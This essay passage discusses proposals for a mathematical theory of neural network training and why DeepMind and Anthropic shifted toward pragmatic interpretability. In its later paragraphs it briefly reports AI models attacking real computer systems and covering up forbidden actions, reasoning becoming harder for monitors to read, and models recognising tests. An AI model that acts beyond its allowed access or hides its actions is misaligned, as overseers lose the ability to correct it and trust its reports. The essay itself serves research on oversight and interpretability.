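Researchers disagree about how to improve on this. Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory of training, which they call "learning mechanics", that makes numerical predictions. They compare this theory to physics and interpretability to biology. The theory would describe large-scale quantities such as the loss and leave out most of the detail, as a theory of gases describes pressure without following each molecule.

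In the two-weight model a × b × x, engineers can calculate where training will end without running it, provided the steps are very small. Many pairs of weights fit the example x = 1, y = 4, but with such small steps a² and b² always grow by the same amount, so a² − b² never changes. Training that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 must therefore end where ab = 4 and a² − b² = 3, at about a = 2.40 and b = 1.66. Realistic networks have similar conserved quantities, and ordinary training with larger steps disturbs them in predictable ways.

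Engineers can also predict roughly where the sharpness of the loss will level off. When they train a network on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness usually climbs to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays near that value. For a learning rate of 0.05, that is about 40. Theorists can explain why it stops there and can closely predict the path of the weights, but they can't yet explain quantitatively why it climbs in realistic networks.

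Some people doubt that such a theory is possible, since able researchers have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that useful networks are fairly recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that other sciences also took decades. They answer the complaint that language models are far too complicated by saying that partial theories such as μP already help. Others say the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is needed, along with a theory of how a network learns from the data.

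A newer objection is that AI will work out the theory first. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI. This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do, and such forecasts have tended to be too cautious. Simon and colleagues also think people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, which is true whether people or AI find the theory.

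Their case is strongest where they name results that would count against them. Many theorists believe that a finite network approximates an infinite one, and that being finite only makes it perform worse, though it needs less computation. Finding a general benefit that only finite size could provide would refute this. They also say that any theory of scaling laws should have to predict the exponents from scratch, which no theory has done in general.

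Even a successful theory of this kind might not predict whether a model will deceive its users. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to deal with meaning on its own, and they hope interpretability will connect it to meaning. The two fields need shared definitions for that. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a computation in a network is, and that the hard part is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature among their open questions.

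### Why two laboratories changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team wrote that the field's useful results had all come from very incomplete understanding, while anything close to a complete account still seemed far out of reach. It also wrote that researchers in this area fool themselves easily. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how low the error had to be to be useful. It learned more from practical tests, such as comparing probes on those autoencoders' features with ordinary probes.

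Nanda's team now starts from a practical goal, picks a measurable task that stands in for it and uses the simplest method that works. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) notes that simple steering worked better than more complex methods on Sonnet 4.5, the team's main example.

One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand what their theories would be good for, let alone within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which can substantially reduce the risks from AI. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that interpretability methods take extra work, and that under the new approach they have to compete with methods that don't examine the model's internals. Projects then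 continue because they score best, whether or not they led to any understanding.

Results on practical tasks can improve without anyone understanding the model better, but so could the reconstruction scores the DeepMind team used before. A practical task measures understanding only if the task requires understanding. For example, researchers exposed the problem with Sonnet's tests by subtracting one vector, without having to know how the model recognises a test.

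A year later, Anthropic's reasons had more to do with its models than with disappointment in the old methods. Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Companies have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read the activations directly. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what the models were "thinking" at the time.

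A monitor of this kind has to be right about rare cases, but researchers often don't know the right answers to check it against. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises this problem for methods that use a language model to describe another model's activations in words. The description can be made up, and nobody can trace it back to a particular part of the activation. Anthropic still does basic research, and Lindsey lists the study of how models think and generalise among the team's current work.

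Two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued that the outlook for reverse-engineering is much better than researchers had feared, the opposite of DeepMind's conclusion. Whether that is true depends largely on the dispute over neurons, and on whether understanding a model's readable parts lets engineers predict how the whole model behaves.
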